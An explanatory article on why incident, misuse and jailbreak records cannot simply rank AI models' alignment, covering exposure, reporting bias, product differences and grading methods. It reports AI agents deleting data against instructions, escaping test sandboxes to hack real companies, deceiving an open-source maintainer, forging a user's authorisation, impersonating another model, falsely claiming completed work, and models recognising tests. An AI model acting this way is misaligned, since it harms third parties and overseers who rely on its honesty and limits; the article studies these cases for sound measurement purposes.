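# Ranking AI models by their real-world incident and misuse records

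## What deployment records are and why a count is not a ranking

A deployment record is any data about an AI model's behaviour or use that someone gathers after the model's release. Examples include a newspaper report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a developer's announcement of how many accounts it closed for fraud, and a prompt published by a security researcher that gets round a model's refusals. Alignment is the degree to which a model's own behaviour follows what its developer and users legitimately intend. Ranking competing models' alignment by counting the entries against each one, with the fewest at the top, can reverse the correct order, even when every entry is true.

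Incident reports, one of three main kinds of deployment record, describe events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on press stories, legal filings and other open sources, does not require proof of cause. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that processes news articles automatically and lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The two totals differ in date and scope, but the gap gives an idea of how much a count depends on who compiles it.

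Abuse statistics are a developer's figures on misuse, which is use that a person intends to be harmful, whether or not the model complies. In one case in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and the company reviewed them and banned the account but did not alert the police. The user was later identified as the suspect in the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A count of bans gives that account the same weight as a spammer's.

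Jailbreak discoveries are the remaining kind. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the filters, monitors, access limits and account rules that a developer places around the model. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm fits better under what Paeth and colleagues call an "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or come to light, and is not an incident.

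### Why look after release at all

Developers already test their models before release, and tests have the advantage that every model can face the same questions. But models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. The answers were scored by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest in that family.

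Those models were answering a direct question, so the scores measure how well they can recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted. It is less clear whether models act on that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists mixed findings: in one experiment, adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In a third, artificially raising or lowering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour by amounts, and in directions, that varied between models. This third result is the most troublesome for a ranking, because the order might survive if every model behaved a little better under test, but need not if some behave better and others worse. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*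 (2026), from Apollo Research, which runs such tests, describes the problem as a growing one for evaluations that examine only a model's outputs.

Tests can also differ from real use. The evaluation transcripts that Li and colleagues collected tend towards short questions and answers. Yet some of the most serious allegations against chatbots concern users who confided in them over thousands of messages, and models differ in how far they degrade over long conversations, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Records from live use, including the samples of live traffic that some developers grade, at least come from the right setting.

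### Four things that one entry can reflect

An entry typically gives a product and a harm. What went wrong is a separate matter, and there are four quite different possibilities.

Some events are misalignment incidents, in which the model acts against the intentions of its user or developer. For example, the AI Incident Database has a report that an OpenClaw agent (a model that acts through software tools on someone's behalf) tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite instructions to stop. If the report is accurate, neither the user nor the developer wanted the agent to do this.

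A record can also describe misuse, in which a person wanted the harm. For example, the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page includes the allegation that ChatGPT helped plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

An incident can also be a capability error, in which the model was used for a legitimate task but wasn't able to do it correctly. Paeth and colleagues cite a Tesla driver-assistance system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They also note that a small probability of "hallucination", a language model's confident invention of facts, can affect thousands of people once an application has millions of users.

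In other incidents, the fault lay outside the model, in a failed safeguard or the operator's own security. Two AI Incident Database entries describe privacy problems that the models didn't cause. In one, OpenAI's software stored user data without encryption until the company issued an update. In the other, over 100,000 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and other products reportedly ended up in search engines through the products' share features.

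Only misalignment incidents bear directly on alignment. Better database security would have prevented the leak without changing the model, and a well-aligned model can still mistake the moon for a traffic light. Misuse is harder to classify, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that complies has departed from what its developer intended. But a misuse record also depends on how many people tried to misuse the model and what filters were in place, so it is at best indirect evidence about alignment.

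This matters because misuse makes up much of the public record. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes lack of capability as well as misalignment, accounts for 22%. A ranking built on the whole database would mostly reflect misuse and other incidents outside that category.

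Sorting the entries is not always possible either. In July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI models in an internal test of hacking ability found a flaw in their sandbox, went beyond its intended network limits and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That looks like misalignment, but it was also a failure of sandbox security. The database's *AI agent system developers* page lists a test that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. How responsible the model was depends on what it could have noticed and what its instructions allowed. The *Software developers* page lists a flood of malicious packages at RubyGems, a software registry. Researchers linked the packages to OpenAI agents, but RubyGems could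 not confirm that an AI was involved at all.

### From incidents to records

Suppose that an analyst has got through the sorting and kept only misalignment incidents. The totals still cannot be compared directly, because each is a product of four quantities:

**recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × detection probability × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in users, conversations, tasks or hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices an incident, and reporting probability is the chance that a noticed incident is disclosed and enters the record in question. Multiplying all four gives the expected number of records, and the actual number will vary around it by chance.

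Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives the example of an incident count that doubles within a year. Systems may be failing more often, detection may have improved, reporting may have improved, or deployment may have doubled, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these four factors. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues use the same decomposition but combine detection and reporting into one factor.

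Ranking models by incident count can go badly wrong. Suppose Model A is popular and fairly well watched, while Model B is small, obscure and worse behaved.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Incident rate | 1 per 10 million | 1 per million |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 50 |
| Share recorded (detection × reporting) | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 5 |

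B's true incident rate is ten times A's, but B has only a quarter as many records. Dividing by exposure corrects only part of the discrepancy. A has one record per 50 million conversations and B has one per 10 million, so B looks five times worse. The remaining factor of two comes from the difference in recording, which usage data can't correct.

A has 20 times B's exposure and twice its recorded share of incidents, so at equal incident rates A would be expected to collect 40 times as many records. B could therefore have 39 times A's incident rate per conversation and still be expected to have fewer records. This means the count doesn't compare how the two models behave. It can still be useful for other purposes, since A did cause more incidents in total, 100 against 50, which might matter to someone deciding where to send investigators.

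The trade magazine Voice&Data reported a tally in which ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, with no system named in most cases. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, the developer page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put OpenAI first with 14% and Meta second with 10%. The developer was unknown in almost half of all incidents. Neither tally divides incidents by usage, so neither can show whether ChatGPT is three times worse than Claude.

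Estimating exposure can considerably change how incident counts should be read. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of bad conversations rose much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of conversations in which one could have occurred rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated rate fell from roughly 60% to a third, a 'fall' that readers would have had no reason to suspect from the entries alone. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbot. The researchers' own simulation found only a 58.6% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation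 fell.

### What disturbs each factor

Four confounders come up again and again when the models belong to different companies, and each enters the formula at a particular place.

A larger user base increases exposure. OpenAI's incident numbers rose sharply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT, as one would expect from a huge increase in use even if behaviour had not changed. The measure of exposure also has to cover the setting where the incidents happened. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so counting it per customer conversation would be meaningless.

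Reporting incentives affect the probability that an incident is reported and the probability that it is detected, because a company decides how much monitoring to pay for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, lists investment in detection as a bias in the abuse disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that looks harder and publishes more will have a longer record. The law does little to reduce this difference. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's reporting duty and the one due in New York from 2027 apply only to a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require developers to tell the public.

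California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so their filings can show how closely a voluntary record follows actual events. Abraham and colleagues compared the filings with the AI Incident Database's monthly entries on self-driving cars. The correlation was 0.123, close to none, and shifting the series by up to six months either way produced no significant match. Some of the gap is natural, since minor collisions often don't make the news. But a record that barely follows collisions in a closely watched industry is a weak guide to how chatbots behave, which nobody has to report in that way.

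A model's incident rate depends on its deployment surface, meaning the product, tools, permissions and users around it. A model in a chat window can only talk, but the same model can delete a mailbox once it has access to one. Its incident rate changes while its alignment stays the same, so the rate describes the model in a particular product, not the model alone. The surface also affects detection, because an owner notices missing emails sooner than slightly bad advice.

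Delays reduce how many incidents have been detected and reported by any given day. The Florida State University shooting took place in April 2025, and the victims' families made their allegations about ChatGPT in 2026. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021, so the delay depends heavily on the kind of harm. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of the events the AI Incident Database logged that autumn had come to light late. A record is therefore incomplete whenever someone reads it, and more so for a recently released model. If model B had launched only last spring and three of its five records had not yet been filed, the count today would be 20 to 2.

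## Choosing what to compare when models run in different products

The imaginary Models A and B each had one incident rate, but a real model has one for each product it runs in. The same weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, can run in a chat app, a programming tool and other companies' software. Each product has its own filters, permissions and users, so before comparing two rates, an analyst has to decide whether each rate should cover a whole model or only its use in one product.

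A ranking can compare bare models, meaning the weights alone, which is closest to what people usually mean when they ask which model is better aligned. It can also compare models with their safeguards, which are what the public can reach. A third option is to compare products. A product adds tools, a particular group of users and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), and it may contain more than one model. The widest unit is the company, whose record also includes leaked databases and badly designed share buttons.

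Ranking products can give a different order from ranking the models inside them, because a mediocre model behind good filters may cause fewer incidents than a better model with none. A school choosing a chatbot should compare products, because its pupils will use the model only through the product. A hospital that plans to build its own software on the same weights will learn little from the product's record. Public records mostly describe products or companies, so ranking the models themselves requires removing the effect of everything around them.

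### One model with two records

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

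Any ranking of bare models must therefore rank Fable and Mythos equally, but their deployment records are unlikely to match. Fable has a larger and less selective public, so it will attract more attempts at misuse, and its filters will stop some of them. Mythos's users have passed checks, but they can ask for sensitive work that Fable's filters block, where a mistake may do more damage. It's hard to guess which will have more incidents per use. The difference can't come from alignment, so the pair is a useful check on any ranking method. If a method meant to rank bare models separates these two, it is measuring the effect of safeguards or users.

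Product names can also hide which model produced an output. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so Mythos has users who never applied for direct access. Fable 5, released in June, automatically sends certain high-risk requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If Opus then gives a harmful answer, the user will report an incident with Fable.

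### Chat, agents and downloaded weights

The same model can do more damage once it has tools, as the mailbox example showed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists several ways tools contribute to incidents: an agent may have more access than its task needs, may be unable to see what a tool has done, or may read a web page with hidden hostile instructions.

Consumer apps also differ from the developer interface, which other businesses use to send requests to a model from their own software. In its own app, the model's developer writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. Through the developer interface, the customer does most of this, and as Ezell and colleagues note, the model's developer may supply no system prompt. This difference can matter a good deal. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer site, the safety instructions in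 the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

A system prompt alone can also cause an incident. In May 2025, a change to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A business using Grok with its own prompt would presumably have seen nothing unusual, so the incident should be attributed to the product. In April 2025, by contrast, GPT-4o began to flatter its users after OpenAI updated it. The fault was in the training, and the updated model kept the name "GPT-4o". An analyst who wants to rank models apart from their products should count the GPT-4o incident but not the Grok one, and should treat GPT-4o before and after the update as two models.

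Open-weight models are the hardest to compare, because anyone can download the weights and run them on hardware that the developer can't see. The developer has no central log, no total of conversations and no accounts to close. Users can also retrain a copy or remove its refusals, so an incident may involve a version that the original developer didn't make. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because one download may serve a single hobbyist and another a hosting company with a million customers. A short incident list for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. An analyst can rank only hosted versions whose hosts keep records.

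### Putting models on the same mix of uses

Even with good records, a difference in how people use two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose models A and B are both available for chat and agent work, with the following figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million uses, chat | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents per million uses, agent work | 50 | 60 |
| Share of use that is agent work | 50% | 5% |
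| Crude rate per million uses | 25.5 | 4.9 |
| Rate per million at an equal mix | 25.5 | 31 |

The crude rate is all incidents divided by all uses. For A it is half of 1 plus half of 50, or 25.5. For B it is 95% of 2 plus 5% of 60, or 4.9. A's crude rate is about five times B's, even though A has the lower rate in both kinds of work, because A's customers give it far more of the work in which incidents are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

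The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates between a town full of pensioners and a town full of students. It applies one standard mix of uses to every model:

**standardised rate = sum, over all surfaces, of (share of the surface in the standard mix × the model's incident rate on that surface)**

With a standard mix of half chat and half agent work, A stays at 25.5, because that is already its mix, and B rises to 31. B's figure is the hypothetical rate it would have if its customers used it as A's do and its rate on each surface stayed the same.

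The choice of standard mix doesn't affect the order in this example, because A has the lower incident rate in both chat and agent work. At B's own mix of 95% chat, for instance, A would have 3.45 incidents per million against B's 4.9. But if B's rate in agent work were 40 instead of 60, B would have the lower rate there while A still had the lower rate in chat, and the order would depend on the mix. A would rank first if agent work made up less than about 9% of the standard mix, and B would if it made up more. In that case it's better to publish each model's rates for chat and agent work than a single ranking, because the ranking would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of weights.

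Standardisation requires an incident count and an exposure figure for every model on every surface, in the same units. Incident reports would have to state whether the model was chatting or acting, and companies would have to split their usage figures the same way. A "use" must also mean something similar in each product, which is awkward when one agent task can run for hours. Finer divisions make the comparison fairer but leave fewer incidents in each group. If B had a million uses in total, its rate for agent work would be based on three incidents. A model has no rate on a surface where it isn't available, so the analyst can only compare models on the surfaces they share.

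Even after this calculation, B's rate in agent work depends on which safety filters were running, so a standardised ranking compares models as their developers deploy them. To compare the models without filters, an analyst would want to give each one the same task and tools. Safety tests can provide those conditions, and in 2026 several such tests affected real people and companies.

### Tests that reached real systems

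Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. In September it added a fourth, older incident that its first review had missed.

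According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar misconfiguration, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. A tally of these cases would give Anthropic four, Google three and Meta one. But the security firm Irregular ran the tests at all three companies, so the tally depends partly on how much each company used Irregular's test environments. A developer that never used them could not appear in the tally.

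Dividing incidents by runs doesn't make the companies' records comparable. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved incidents, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whatever the exercise. The Associated Press gives no run totals for Meta or Google. Anthropic warned that even the incidents involving its own three models "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

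The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a single cyber challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

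| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models never did, but that is weak evidence of good behavior because they had only 44 runs between them. If those runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that goes out of bounds in 3% of its runs would have about a 75% chance of completing nine without an incident.

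These percentages come from test conditions that AISI set up, so they aren't deployment rates. AISI deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it notes that the public can't buy the models in that configuration. The task was to attack a network, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 17 independent events. The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

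Safeguards can greatly change a model's incident record. Anthropic replayed the transcripts of its first three incidents through Fable 5's cyber filters and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The opening instructions, which described an attack, triggered the filters. In normal deployment, the record would therefore have shown a blocked request, but not how the model behaves once an attack is under way. A different safeguard, which screens each action of Anthropic's programming agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of an internal research model's actions, possibly because that model's work looked like an ordinary exercise. A ranking of these models with that safeguard on could easily differ from one with it off.

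The tests are still better evidence about bare models than anything in the public incident databases, because evaluators can repeat the tests. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox during other technical work.

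| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 is third worst in the first and best in the second. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, all eight models scored zero. The rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely the scenarios rank its models.

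The finding that Mythos 5 is unusually reckless in offensive cyber tasks does hold up fairly well. AISI's runs and the first column of the table both support it. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic also replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Once an attack was under way, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a decision that would leave Mythos 5's successor with no AISI record to compare.

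### Assigning blame between model and operator

An operator is whoever sets a model's task, tools and limits, and in all these tests the operator made mistakes too. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries that talk of models "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, focuses more on the models, which repeatedly chose routes that their operators had not authorised. He thinks that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a persistent problem that isn't specific to one company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the cases together at all. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet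 by accident and AISI did so deliberately.

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training data or the system prompt, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or excessive permissions, trigger the failure. Cognitive errors are the agent's misreadings and bad decisions during the task. An incident can have causes of all three kinds, so the fault may not lie with the model or the operator alone. To find out how much each cause contributed, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Public databases seldom have these, since reporting is voluntary and the logs can be sensitive.

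Anthropic had all of this material and still changed its mind. In July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, where the harness is the software and settings around the model. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned, both in interpreting evidence to justify continuing and in pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The July judgement had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. AISI also returned to the question after its first report, and AISI (2026) separately examined how alignment failures had contributed to its incident.

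Anthropic changed its verdict largely because of reruns, in which its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign in July, but it continued in most reruns. Anyone judging by the original log alone would have ranked it best of the three, partly because it happened to stop in that run.

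These cases suggest fairly concretely what an investigator needs. The investigator needs the model's full instructions, including anything they said about scope. Anthropic's prompts never told the models which systems were off limits, and the operator was responsible for that omission. The investigator also needs the network settings, tool permissions and active safeguards to check whether the instructions were true and what the set-up allowed. The log should contain every action and every response from the outside world, because a model's stated reasons can mislead a reader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Finally, someone must know the exact model version and be able to run it again.

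Outsiders rarely have even the first item. Transluce, a research lab, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently say whose agents they were. In another case on the Associated Press timeline, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, so a good part of the blame lies with whoever let it do that on live sites. Someone who knew only about the false tip would probably record a misalignment incident.

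## Collecting and classifying public incident reports

People outside AI companies rarely have the logs or reruns that an investigation needs, so they usually compare models using public reports. Whoever collects those reports has to decide where to look, what counts as an incident, when two reports describe the same event, and which company to name. These decisions can considerably change a company's incident count, and they affect some companies more than others.

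The AI Incident Database's editors group reports into incidents and treat an ongoing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident. According to Abraham and colleagues, the database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, based on 5,300 reports. The OECD monitor builds its entries by clustering news stories. It lists both incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

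*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two with the AIAAIC Repository, another curated database. Removing hazards and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so any count from the combined list mostly reflects what one automated system found in the news.

Naming the responsible company takes judgement too. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers of the system, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues, who use the EU AI Act's definitions, name only Meta. Of the 3,828 incidents the researchers attributed to malicious actors and misuse, 1,706 had no identifiable provider or deployer.

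General databases also seldom record how an AI agent came to do harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, present a catalogue designed to record this. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and merged the 602 candidates they found into 487 records. Each record needs a source the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it.

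The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The first record counts as realised harm and the second doesn't, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The split depends heavily on how an event became public:

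| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are in the last two rows, where people were mostly looking for weaknesses. A company whose products interest security researchers will therefore have more records. One security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. The ten largest sites supplied about half of the 336.

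The 92 failures with no attacker are the most relevant to alignment, but even these include faults in self-driving systems and cases where an agent may just have made a mistake. Kumar and colleagues say the registry does not support vendor rankings because it does not measure exposure. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so there is no independent measure of their agreement. The curators marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent had acted. Depending on how these are classified, between 27% and 42% of agent-caused records involved realised harm. The curators declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

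### Searching posts on X

Many cases of an agent disobeying its user never make the news, because the damage is a few lost files and the story is technical. Users do complain about them online, often with a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts to build a prototype monitoring system at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. They include scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly acting against the user's wishes or concealing something without an obvious misaligned goal. Their list therefore matches misalignment incidents more closely than anything in the general databases.

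The researchers collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a term suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then discarded posts with no plausible connection to scheming, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 posts, about one in 205, scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 unique incidents.

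The score measures how strong and credible the evidence is. A 3 means a mundane error is at least as likely as scheming. A 5 means the evidence is clear and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A 7 requires verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. Under the instructions, the model must choose the lower score when two could apply, give 0 to a post without a transcript, and exclude or heavily penalise hallucinations, jailbreaks, jokes and complaints about political bias.

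Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Raising the cut-off by one point would remove 74% of them. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post that shamed him by name. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do anything like this.

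The examples vary widely in how much they establish. In one, Claude wrote itself a message authorising it to deploy a website, deployed the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message, which is hard to explain as a slip. Other cases rest partly on a model's confession after the user accused it. This is weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with accusations. The researchers advise caution where the main evidence is a model's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. They also concede that the worst harms in the collection, such as deleted databases, may have happened because models misunderstood their instructions.

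Even a well-documented incident can be hard to assign to a model. In one case, a user asked an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi model to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. An analyst who searched the incident summaries for product names would count this against both Claude and Kimi.

### Deciding which posts describe the same event

The researchers removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped incident summaries with similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least loosely similar, which left 690 groups. Finally, a review of every group with three or more posts split some and joined others, bringing the total to 698. The paper calls this last stage manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for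 manual review.

Without this work, one story could have dominated the results. An OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, and this story accounts for 112 of the 895 posts but only one of the 698 incidents.

Merging can also combine reports of separate incidents. The software had grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, although each described a different user losing something different, and the review separated them. This error is more likely for a product with many users, because two unrelated incidents are more likely to share its name and a common action such as deletion. The review didn't cover groups of two posts, so some false merges may remain there.

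The review made the opposite error with Replit, splitting a group of five posts into five incidents. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the five are later reports of events already on the list, and a third is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents, which leaves two separate Replit events. One of them, the deletion of a production database during a code freeze, looks like the event that Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, three months before the collection period began. Three extra entries hardly matter in a total of 698, but they more than double the number that this group contributes to Replit's record.

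### How far to trust the grader

Before grading the full set, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine language models on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

**kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two humans had an agreement score of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of 0.77 with the humans' consensus, the highest of the nine models, and was also the most consistent when rescoring the same posts.

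The 0.70 measures agreement between two individuals, while the 0.77 measures Claude's agreement with a consensus, usually the average of two people's scores. Averaging cancels some individual quirks, which makes a consensus easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't show that Claude grades better than a person.

The test is also fairly weak evidence of how well the grader makes the most important decision, whether a post scores 4 or 5. Squaring the differences means that a one-point disagreement barely lowers kappa, yet the point between 4 and 5 decides whether a post is counted. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with no evidence of it, whereas almost all real posts contain no such evidence. If the grader wrongly passed one in a thousand of the posts that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be false.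 A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low.

The grader also belongs to one of the model families being counted, Claude. One incident concerns the grader itself, Claude Opus 4.6, which falsely told a user that it had saved files to disk. It might grade its own family leniently or, if its developer trained it to be self-critical, unusually harshly. Even without such a bias, it might be better at reading screenshots of Claude's coding tool than of a rival's, and so rate that evidence as stronger. The published agreement figures combine posts about all products, so they can't show whether the grader treats posts about Claude differently.

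A grader that favours its own model family would distort a ranking much more than a trend. Suppose two companies each have 100 posts that deserve a 5, and the grader, a model from one of them, gives a lower score to a fifth of the posts about its own family. That company would then have 80 incidents and the other 100, even though their models behaved identically. The bias would barely affect the total's month-to-month growth, as long as each company's share of the posts stayed about the same.

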